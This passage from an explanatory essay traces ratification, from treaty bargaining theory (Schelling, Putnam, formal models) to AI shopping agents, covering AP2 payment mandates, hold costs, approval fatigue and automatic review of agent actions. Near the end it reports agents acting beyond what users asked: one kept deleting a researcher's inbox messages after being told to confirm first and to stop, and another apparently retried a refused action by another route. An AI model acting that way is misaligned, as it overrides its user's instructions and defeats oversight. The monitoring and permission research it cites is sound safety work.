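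Negotiators also still use "ad referendum" in its older sense, for a text they have agreed on but not signed. On 14 August 2009 the United States and Colombia announced that they had reached a provisional agreement ad referendum to give American forces access to Colombian military bases. The two governments reviewed the text and signed it in full on 30 October, so there was no provisional signature to confirm.

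The review did not settle whether the agreement needed approval from Colombia's Congress. The government treated it as an extension of older agreements and did not send it to Congress. In August 2010 the country's Constitutional Court held that the agreement could have no effect in Colombia until Congress approved it, and the next government never asked Congress to do so.

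## 1960 to 2026: what a second decision does to the bargain

For three centuries lawyers had argued about whether a government could refuse a treaty that its envoy had signed. By the 1950s almost nobody denied that it could, and economists and political scientists began to ask how the chance of a refusal changes the terms of a treaty. Rulers had once given their envoys generous powers so that other governments would put more trust in what the envoys promised. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can sometimes gain by having less authority.

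### Schelling's case for limited authority

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but hopes to get it for $16,000. If he tells the seller that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. But if he makes a binding bet with a third person that loses him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet then has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A company's agent is in the same position if the directors have authorised him to pay no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months.

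Schelling applied the idea to governments. If an American administration is free to make concessions, other countries may assume it would rather give way than let talks fail. If a law limits what it may concede, and Congress will plainly not meet in time to change that law, the administration's position is visibly firm. The essay became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. In the later edition, Schelling (1980) also questions the usual advice to choose good negotiators and give them complete flexibility, because a negotiator's power "often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions".

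The tactic works only if the other side can see the limit and believes in it. A public constitution meets this condition, but an envoy's secret instructions could not. Even a visible limit may not hold. In Schelling's example, the seller could pay the holder of the bet a small sum to release the buyer. And if the buyer has bound himself to pay no more than $16,000 while the seller has bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale. Schelling thought all such tactics risked stalemate.

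### Putnam's two-level game

Schelling's buyer fixes his limit before the talks start, and nobody has to decide anything afterwards. When a treaty needs approval at home, people who have read the finished text still have to decide whether to approve it. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) describes a leader in this position as playing a "two-level game", bargaining with foreign governments at one table and with domestic legislators, ministries and interest groups at the other. A deal has to be acceptable at both.

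Putnam used "ratification" for any domestic decision that a deal needs, formal or informal. If trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund, ratification in his sense has failed. Later writers on bargaining use the word in much the same way and call whoever makes the decision the ratifier.

The central idea is the win-set, the set of all deals that the people at home would approve in a yes-or-no vote. Any change to the text counts as a rejection unless the other side accepts it, much as under Oppenheim's rule on ratifying a treaty with changes. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

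Suppose Portugal and Morocco can share 100 million euros from a joint fishery but will get nothing if they fail to agree. Left to themselves, their negotiators would split the money equally. Now suppose everyone knows that the Portuguese parliament will reject any treaty that gives Portugal less than 60 million. Morocco does better to accept 40 million than to get nothing, so the limit on Portugal's negotiator gains Portugal 10 million.

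If Morocco's parliament insists on at least 30 million, the win-sets still overlap, and any treaty that gives Portugal between 60 and 70 million can pass. But if it insists on 45 million, the two parliaments together demand 105 million, so no treaty can satisfy both. Each country ends up with nothing, although an equal split would have given each 50 million.

A parliament that cared only about the money would accept 55 million rather than nothing. Putnam argues that voters compare a deal with no deal, and that some of them lose little if talks fail. A member for an inland district may not mind if the fishery talks collapse, but may lose votes by supporting a treaty that the coastal towns hate. The parliament's minimum is therefore political, and the other country has to judge whether it is real.

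American negotiators often appeal to the Senate's two-thirds rule in this way. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least sixty-seven senators would have to accept the treaty. In 1978 the Senate approved each of the two canal treaties with sixty-eight votes, one more than required.

### Breaking a deal and failing to deliver it

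The two-thirds rule also makes other countries warier of dealing with the United States. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which a negotiator cannot get the deal approved at home. In the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to give up the American Selling Price, a method of valuing certain imports that raised the tariffs on them, but Congress did not approve the change. In 1974 Congress guaranteed a straight yes-or-no vote on trade deals, partly to reassure other governments.

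A government that expects to negotiate again may keep its word to protect its reputation. Concern for reputation does much less to prevent involuntary defection, since an honest president may still lack the votes to ratify.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a failure to ratify is voluntary or involuntary, and a government that has changed its mind can blame its legislature, much as rulers used to blame envoys for exceeding secret instructions. The American failure to ratify the Treaty of Versailles looks involuntary because President Wilson wanted the treaty, but Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 per cent of senators would have accepted it with certain reservations, and that Britain and France would have accepted those too. Wilson refused, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." In effect the negotiator also has a veto, so fewer deals may be possible than the win-sets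 suggest.

Putnam also gives a reason not to settle everything at home before the talks. Suppose that 45 per cent of a legislature would accept only treaty A, another 45 per cent only treaty B, and the remaining 10 per cent either. Either treaty would then win 55 per cent of the votes against no treaty, so the negotiator can bring home whichever the other country prefers. If the legislature had chosen between them in advance, it would have ruled one out. The early American practice of having the Senate approve Washington's instructions had this drawback.

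### When nobody knows what the ratifier will accept

Negotiators seldom know the least the other side would accept. Putnam found that negotiators at the 1978 Bonn summit, where the United States, Germany and Japan exchanged promises on energy and economic policy, were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics.

In the fishery example, suppose that Portugal makes a single offer of *x* million euros to Morocco and keeps the rest, and that Portugal's own parliament will accept anything. Morocco's parliament ratifies if the offer is at least its minimum. Portugal knows only that this minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 70. For offers in that range, the chance of ratification is (*x* − 30)/40, so Portugal's average return in millions is

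(100 − *x*)(*x* − 30)/40.

A higher offer makes ratification more likely but leaves Portugal with less if it happens. The two effects balance when 100 − *x* equals *x* − 30, which gives an offer of 65.

| Offer to Morocco | Chance of ratification | Portugal's average return | Morocco's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1/2 | 25 | 25 |
| 60 | 3/4 | 30 | 45 |
| 65 | 7/8 | 30.6 | 56.9 |
| 70 | 1 | 30 | 70 |

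If Portugal had known that the minimum was 50 million, it would have offered 50 million and kept the other 50 million. Not knowing costs it more than 19 million on average. Morocco gains about 7 million of this. Neither country gets the other 12.5 million, because the treaty fails one time in eight, leaving both with nothing even though neither government has broken a promise.

Portugal could also offer 70 and be certain of ratification. This would cost it only 0.6 million on average, and a cautious government would probably do it. If Portugal had better information and knew that the minimum was between 45 and 55, its best offer would be 55, which would be certain of ratification. For ranges centred on 50, taking a risk gives Portugal a better average result only when the range is wider than about 33 million.

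Morocco benefits from the uncertainty here because a better offer makes its parliament more likely to agree. If the vote depended on something the terms could not change, such as a coming election, Portugal would have no reason to offer more. In that case, Putnam expects the other side to ask for extra concessions, since a doubtful promise is worth less to it, and perhaps to exaggerate its doubts.

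On this account, a negotiator does best by convincing the other side that the proposed deal will certainly pass and that a slightly worse one will fail. President Carter managed this in 1978. He sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn before the summit and then explained his political problems to Chancellor Helmut Schmidt. Schmidt came to believe that Carter could not lift controls on American oil prices at once but could do so by 1981.

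Offering a choice may also help a proposer who cannot predict what the other side will veto. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) shows that, under certain conditions, both sides do better if the proposer lets the other side choose from a range of options than if it makes a single offer after informal talks. The result depends on the side with the veto not always wanting more. Morocco's parliament would take the largest sum on any list, but it might well prefer one length of fishing season over both shorter and longer ones.

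### Formal models of ratification

In *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power* (1997), the economists Haller and Holden considered a large group that has to bargain through an agent and whose members each care only about their own share. They showed that the group can win more by requiring a supermajority to ratify, but that a minority may then reject a deal that would have benefited the group.

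The fishery example roughly illustrates both effects. Suppose the minimums of each parliament's members are spread evenly between 30 and 70 million. A treaty then wins half the votes in a country's parliament if it gives that country 50 million, and two thirds if it gives about 57 million. If only Morocco's parliament votes, a two-thirds rule raises what Portugal must offer by about 7 million. If both parliaments vote under that rule, they need about 113 million between them, so every treaty fails.

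Sethi and Yoo (2024), in *Group bargaining*, found a similar advantage for two groups that divide a fixed sum. A group of any size gets a larger total share when it requires a larger majority, and the gains are spread more evenly among its members. The University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* explains why with an imaginary treaty between the United States and Canada. Under a simple majority, Canada could offer a deal that was good for only 26 of the 50 states, but under the two-thirds rule it has to satisfy 34, so it must concede more.

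Letting a small committee shape the deal has the opposite effect in this model. Members outside the committee know they will never get to design a better deal for themselves, so they settle for less. Sethi and Yoo's example is the 1944 water treaty between the United States and Mexico. The United States received more water from the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use, and let Mexico take more from the Colorado River, which Californian farmers relied on. Tom Connally of Texas chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which handled important parts of the negotiation.

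Sethi and Yoo think the two-thirds rule limited how far Mexico could play the states off against each other. The case is weak evidence for this, because the Senate consented by 76 votes to 10, far more than the rule required.

Humphreys (2007), in *Strategic Ratification*, found that a ratifier often changes the outcome of a negotiation even if it prefers every possible deal to none. In most earlier models, a ratifier matters only if it would rather have no deal than the one proposed. According to the win-set argument, Humphreys's ratifier should have no effect, since it would approve anything. In his model, two negotiators take turns making proposals, possibly on several subjects at once, and must negotiate again if the ratifier rejects their deal. Everyone loses something from delay, but the ratifier can still turn down an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one next time.

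Putting numbers into one of his examples shows how. Two negotiators divide 100, and the ratifier receives a small fraction of whatever the second negotiator gets. Each negotiator values money in the next round at 80 per cent of money now. Without a ratifier, the first negotiator offers 44. The second accepts because if he refused, he could propose to keep 56 in the next round, which is worth only 44 to him today.

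The bargain changes if the treaty also needs approval from a more patient ratifier, who values the next round's money at 90 per cent. A share of 56 in the next round is worth about 50 to her today, so she would reject a treaty that gave her side 44. The first negotiator has to satisfy her, and under Humphreys's formula, his offer rises to 64. If she received no part of either share, she would gain nothing by refusing, and the offer would stay at 44.

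Humphreys concludes that Schelling was right in a wide range of cases, provided that failure hurts everyone, but he also finds cases where both negotiators lose. This can happen when they are impatient and agree enough that each would accept the other's favourite proposal. They then have to win over a patient ratifier with different priorities by making a concession that suits neither negotiator.

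What a negotiator and his ratifier disagree about also matters. The negotiator gains if the ratifier takes a harder line than he does on an issue the two countries dispute. But if the ratifier disagrees with him on an issue where the two negotiators agree, the other country can win the ratifier over with a concession that doesn't help the negotiator.

Koenig and Slapin (2004) cite work by Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff in which a hawkish legislature helps its government only up to a point. If their preferences are too far apart, the deal reflects what the legislature wants more than what the government wants.

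The results are less clear when both sides can limit their own freedom to concede. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, modelled two negotiators who both face limits at home, and found that the advantage depends on how those limits compare. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, followed Schelling in attaching a penalty to backing down from a demand, and found that bargainers who know each other well still agree immediately.

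Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) were less optimistic about negotiations that require everyone's consent. In their model, players can declare in advance the least they will accept. Under unanimity, there is always a stable outcome that wastes some of the gains, but no such outcome exists under any majority or supermajority rule. The unanimity result applies to a two-party treaty because both states must consent, although the model also allows efficient outcomes when there are few players and their declarations are likely to bind. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), an experiment with language models, majority rule produced a change in 15 of 24 runs and unanimity in only 2 of 24.

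### Whether constrained negotiators get better terms

The evidence from real negotiations is less developed than the theory. Researchers can see the treaty that a constrained government signed, but not the one it would have signed without the constraint. They also tend to miss talks that never started because everyone expected a legislature to refuse.

Some of the best support comes from trade talks between the European Union and the United States. Clark, Duchesne and Meunier, in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* (2000), argue that the EU often succeeds against the Americans because its unusual institutions strengthen its negotiators in the way Schelling described. The European Commission negotiates for all the member states and cannot easily go beyond the terms their governments have set.

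This explanation is plausible, but it reasons backwards from the EU's successes, and the EU's large market would give its negotiators power under any institutions. The United States was also Schelling's own example of a government limited in what it could agree to. The study can still fit his argument if the side with the tighter limits has the advantage. That side may be the EU, because American trade deals usually need only ordinary majorities in Congress, not two thirds of the Senate.

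Other research has found little sign of a general advantage. Hug and Koenig (2002), who studied the negotiation of the EU's Amsterdam treaty, remark that the case studies Putnam published with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson in 1993 give hardly any general support to the simple version of his hypothesis. One possible reason is that a smaller win-set can exclude good deals as well as bad ones. Humphreys notes a model by Thomas Hammond and Brandon Prins in which a ratifier can help or hurt either negotiator, or both, depending on what each of them wants.

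The US Senate amended Hay's canal treaty with Britain in 1900, and the Colombian senate rejected another canal treaty in 1903, with very different results. The treaty Britain accepted in 1901 gave the American senators much of what they had wanted. It cancelled an 1850 agreement that barred either country from controlling a canal alone, and it dropped a ban on fortifying one. Britain was at war in South Africa and wanted good relations with Washington, so it had reason to make a better offer.

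Many Colombian senators had voted against the treaty because they wanted more money, and they expected another round of talks. The United States instead paid newly independent Panama the ten million dollars it had offered Colombia.

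## Two-stage commitment for AI agents that make deals

An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, can now compare shops, fill a basket and pay for a user. Its designers have to decide when a deal binds the user, and their choices are much like those rulers had with envoys. The user can authorize the agent in advance to make binding deals within certain limits, or review the finished deal and then decide whether to accept it.

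The lawyers who wrote rules for these agents drew on agency law and earlier rules on electronic commerce, and the engineers drew on payment security. Neither group borrowed from diplomacy. The comparison with treaties was made later, and it is imperfect because a shop can sue a customer who refuses to pay, whereas Prussia could not sue the grand duke of Luxembourg.

### When a program's act binds its user

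In many countries, a program can already conclude a contract that no person has looked at. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) notes that forty-nine American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets automated processes form agreements. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Australia's Electronic Transactions Act likewise upholds a contract between two automated systems even if nobody reviewed the individual steps.

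UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 5, a contract cannot be denied validity solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on who an automated action is attributed to. If they have not agreed, it is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law treats these systems as tools with no will of their own, and starts from the principle that a business using one bears the risk of what it does.

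A user whose program ignored private settings generally remains bound, which is close to Grotius's view of envoys. Under Article 8, an exception that countries may leave out, the other side cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Suppose a small restaurant's ordering program buys 4,000 kilos of rice instead of 40. A wholesaler that has supplied the restaurant for years should notice the mistake, so it could not insist on payment. If the program had ordered 60 kilos, the wholesaler would have had no reason to suspect a mistake, and the restaurant would be bound by the order even if its settings showed that the program should have bought 40.

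The parties can still reserve a second decision, since article 5 does not override a contract that requires a person to take part. But a buyer who wants to make the final decision has to arrange that beforehand, as the United States did in its full powers of 1797.

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model rules, published its own proposals for consumers in May 2025. Under article 6, suppliers of digital assistants must build in either confirmation or objection by the consumer, or let the consumer opt out entirely. If the consumer does nothing, a deal that needs confirmation lapses, while one open to objection goes ahead. Article 22 limits the consumer's responsibility when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. The institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises an event at which Sophia Tang of Wuhan University questioned whether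 such protection was fair to traders.

None of this settles how often an agent should consult its user. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines someone telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction gives a goal but almost no limits, and Kolt asks when the agent must come back for consent. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) predicts that courts will instinctively turn to agency law, but argues that lawyers lack good doctrines for the problems ahead.

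### A purchase under Google's protocol

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with more than sixty other organisations in September 2025. At the time, agents usually stopped before a purchase and waited for the user's approval, according to VentureBeat's *Google's new Agent Payments Protocol*. AP2 was meant to let them complete the purchase. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets standards for secure sign-in, announced that it would develop shared standards from AP2 and a similar scheme by Mastercard.

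AP2 authorises agents through "mandates", digitally signed permissions that share a name with the Roman contract behind the mandate theory. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy. A payment mandate shows the credential provider, the firm that holds the buyer's payment details, what the agent may pay. A closed mandate covers one particular purchase, while an open mandate sets only limits.

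Suppose a woman asks her agent to find a washing machine and stays to approve the purchase. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps:

1. The agent fills a basket with the shop's system.
2. The shop signs the checkout, which records what it is selling, and asks for a mandate.
3. The agent chooses a payment method and draws up closed mandates for this checkout.
4. A separate program, the "trusted surface", shows her the mandates. She approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the program signs them with her key.
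5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the current basket and starts the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout, and the agent receives signed receipts.

The fourth step matters most because an agent describing its own deal could get it wrong. The trusted surface must therefore run on ordinary code, not a language model. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent as a potential attacker.

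The shop signs before the buyer does. *AP2 Mandates*, which sets the rules for using AP2 with a related shopping protocol called UCP, requires the shop to sign every checkout and forbids it to complete a purchase without the buyer's mandate. For a while, then, the shop has signed and the buyer is still free to decline. States avoid this in two-party treaties by exchanging ratifications at the same moment.

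Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, gives the example of a buyer who wants concert tickets the moment they go on sale. She may not be at her screen then, so she can sign open mandates in advance. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, these can specify the permitted shops and items, a budget, a range of amounts and a period. When the agent finds tickets, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with her open ones. The shop and the credential provider then check the purchase against her limits.

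This removes much of the old difficulty over secret instructions, because the people who need to rely on the buyer's limits can check them. The shop does not need to see the budget, which is part of the payment mandate. It signs its checkout before it receives any mandate, so it cannot use the buyer's maximum to set its price. But a hidden limit gives the agent none of the bargaining strength that Schelling found in a visible one.

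If it is unclear whether a purchase fits the limits, the shop or the credential provider can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the finished deal. Swiss deputies did much the same when their instructions did not cover a proposal. AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. An agent may not present another mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the last one, because otherwise it could use the same authority twice.

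### Three ways to commit

AP2's two modes correspond to advance authority and fresh review. Provisional acceptance is a middle option, in which the agent's acceptance works like a signature ad referendum.

| | Advance authority | Provisional acceptance | Fresh review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user does | Signs limits and promises to honour any deal within them | Confirms or drops a deal that the agent has accepted | Reads the finished deal and decides |
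| When the deal binds the user | When the agent closes it | On confirmation, counted from the agent's acceptance | On approval |
| Closest treaty practice | Full powers with a promise to ratify | Signature ad referendum | Ratification as a free decision |
| Example for AI agents | AP2 with the user absent | In part, draft terms for businesses | AP2 with the user present |

Advance authority suits the seller best because the seller can rely on the deal at once. The user bears the risk that a purchase is within the limits but still wrong. For example, the agent might buy a cheap washing machine that is too wide for the kitchen. Consumers sometimes get a second decision anyway, because European Union law lets them withdraw from most online purchases within fourteen days. Tickets for a concert on a fixed date are an exception.

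Provisional acceptance has no full counterpart in AP2. The closest counterpart is *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute has not adopted. It offers clauses for businesses whose systems deal with each other repeatedly. In one version, a business does not have to honour an "unexpected outcome" but can accept it by giving prompt notice.

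That is narrower than signing ad referendum, because ordinary deals bind at once and only unexpected ones are open to a second decision. The clause also sets no effective date for an accepted deal and leaves open what happens if the business neither accepts nor refuses. Another version in the draft treats silence more clearly. A business that fails to object promptly remains bound, so the other side knows the deal stands without chasing an answer.

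Much depends on what counts as unexpected, and the draft's three definitions reopen the argument between Grotius and Bynkershoek. The first compares the system's action with limits written into the contract, which both businesses can read. The second relies on what the parties could reasonably expect. The third uses the user's settings, which the other business may never see. The draft reduces this problem by requiring each business to make its settings match the contract, but a business that regrets a deal may still be the only one able to show what its settings were.

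Backdating can matter even in ordinary trade. If a carrier allots space on a ship in the order of acceptance, a provisional acceptance that keeps its original date holds the buyer's place in the queue, and other customers wait behind a booking that may never become firm.

The arrangement is most useful when several deals depend on one another. A user may need a flight, a hotel and a conference ticket, but only if the agent can book all three. If the agent could hold each one provisionally, it would not risk paying for a hotel in a city the user cannot reach. Database engineers use a similar method, called two-phase commit, to make a change in several databases, either in all of them or none. Each database reports that it is ready and locks the affected records until a coordinator gives the final order. If the coordinator crashes before then, the records can stay locked. Similarly, if a buyer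 stops responding, the seller's goods can stay on hold, and the seller may lose money.

### What waiting costs the seller

Suppose a seller holds a price of 1,000 euros for four days while a buyer decides whether to confirm. At the end of the four days, the market price will be either 900 or 1,100 euros, with equal probability.

| Market price after four days | Buyer's best choice | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
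|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | Confirm at 1,000 | 100 | −100 |
| 900 | Decline and buy elsewhere | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 50 | −50 |

If the deal had bound both sides from the start, the seller would have gained 100 when the market fell and lost 100 when it rose, for an average of zero. The buyer's freedom to decline removes the seller's gains and leaves the losses. Traders call this kind of right an option and charge for it.

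Raising the held price is a poor way to prevent the seller's loss. At 1,050 the buyer still confirms only if the market has reached 1,100, so the seller still loses 25 on average. Raising the price to 1,100 eliminates the loss but makes the hold worthless to the buyer.

A deadline works better. If daily price changes are independent, the typical price movement grows with the square root of the time, so a quarter of the time halves it. In this market, a one-day hold would cost the seller about 25 and a one-hour hold about 5. Many people could answer a message on their phone within an hour, so a short deadline is far more practical for a purchase than it was for a treaty.

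The seller can also charge a separate, non-refundable fee, and a fee of 50 covers the average loss exactly. A deposit that counts towards the price has to be larger, because the seller gains from it only if the buyer declines. That happens half the time, so a deposit of 50 still leaves an average loss of 25. A deposit of 100 covers the whole loss, because a buyer facing a market price of 900 then loses as much by declining as by confirming.

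Buyers could also accept duties during the waiting period, much as article 18 of the Vienna Convention restrains a state that has signed. An agent might have to promise not to hold the same goods with several sellers. Without that promise, a buyer who could resell the goods might hold ten lots at 1,000, then take them all if the market rose and drop them if it fell, for an average gain of 500. AP2's rule on open mandates targets double spending and would not prevent an agent from holding goods with several sellers.

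A buyer could instead promise to decline only if the agent had made a mistake. If the seller can check a claimed mistake against limits that both have seen, the hold costs the seller little, because the agent's mistakes don't depend on market prices. If the seller can't check, the buyer can allege a mistake whenever the price falls.

The seller might also insist on being free to withdraw until the buyer confirms. Neither side could then exploit the other, but in this market the seller would withdraw if the price were 1,100 and the buyer would decline if it were 900, so they would never trade at 1,000.

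These figures assume that every buyer watches the market. If only a share *q* of buyers watch it and the rest confirm without checking, the average loss is 50*q* euros. If one buyer in ten watches, the average loss is 5 euros, which many shops would accept. The seller's loss therefore depends on how many buyers use their second decision.

### Whether people review what agents ask

In the eighteenth century ratification was often close to automatic, and clicking an approval button can become just as automatic. Most measurements of this come from coding agents, which ask users for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

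Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

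The testers worked in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own projects or money. But the testers became less careful as they saw more prompts, and this is more likely due to repetition than to the lack of personal risk.

Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it submits for approval. A plan covers a whole piece of work, so it is closer to a treaty text than a single command is. The two rejection rates do not measure the same thing, since a user may reject a sound plan because another approach seems better. Still, the difference suggests that people consider a request when it presents a real choice.

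Many approval prompts don't tell users enough about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files to user review. In 80 of the 105, users had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. AP2's approval screen is easier to judge because most buyers understand an item and a price.

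Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people with no professional software background each supervise an agent doing everyday tasks over a simulated day. Seven of the agent's eighteen actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action, and a second left the decisions to a model. The third wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

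The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. Their block rate for unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved everything, and 14.5 points lower than the model's. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 245 unrequested actions they faced, 148 went ahead, 133 of them with a participant's approval.

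Fatigue alone does not explain these results, because the group with the most prompts blocked the most. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and some participants may have welcomed actions they had not requested. The finding about the rules matters more for AP2. Most people who could have settled a matter in advance left the decision for later and then usually said yes.

Software practitioners may behave similarly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) finds that they keep approving an agent's requests partly out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and not necessarily because they trust it more. It suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, with the strongest warnings on the steps that are hardest to reverse. One practitioner refused several requests, then watched the agent try another route and could not tell whether it was still complying with the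 refusal.

A second decision therefore needs enforcement from outside the agent. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. In AP2, the shop enforces the decision by refusing to complete a purchase without a valid mandate. Yan built a program that similarly checks each action the agent proposes before it reaches an outside service, and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. The program has to recognise what each tool can do, and its classifications matched human judgments of the main effect for 90 out of 100 unfamiliar tools.

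Approval screens can also fail because they show one step at a time. Someone who would never have approved spending 450 euros may approve five separate purchases of 90 euros. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using four screens. Two screens contained identical facts, but one listed them chronologically and the other arranged them around their combined consequence.

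### Committing at once

The remaining option is to have a second program review the agent's proposals. Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code in August 2026 for most individual and team plans. In the test where people had refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, the program blocked 89 per cent, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking its user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

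Purchases are harder to review automatically than commands that destroy data, because such commands are bad for almost everyone, but the right washing machine depends on the buyer's kitchen. Automatic review would also hurt sellers if a program compared every held price with the market just before the deadline. The program would never confirm out of habit, so *q* would rise to 1 and the seller's full loss of 50 would return. Sellers would then have good reason to charge for holds or stop offering them.

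An agent that can commit immediately doesn't need a person to review each deal, and some deals are impossible if it has to wait. Tickets sell out, and a price that falls to the buyer's chosen level may rise again before she sees the agent's message. *Generative Gap Filling* predicts that agents will make many more small bargains worthwhile, and reviewing such a bargain could easily take more of a person's attention than the bargain is worth.

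The price above which a purchase is worth reviewing depends on the share of mistakes the reviewer catches. Suppose that one purchase in 200 is a mistake that loses the whole price, and that a careful review takes 50 cents' worth of the buyer's time. If the reviewer caught every mistake, review would be worthwhile for purchases above 100 euros. At the 13.6 per cent that Anthropic's testers caught, the threshold would be about 735 euros, and at 5 per cent it would be 2,000. Shopping mistakes may be easier to spot than the dangerous commands those testers reviewed, but on these figures a few careful reviews of large purchases make more sense than a prompt for each small one.

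*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which people can each do well by relying on AI without checking it, yet lower the standards they all depend on. Similarly, if hardly any buyers checked what their agents bought, a seller could fill orders with the worst goods that still met the usual limits and seldom hear a complaint. Hila proposes shared norms and institutions that commit individuals to checking. For purchases, one such norm could be that payment systems always require a person's approval above a set sum.
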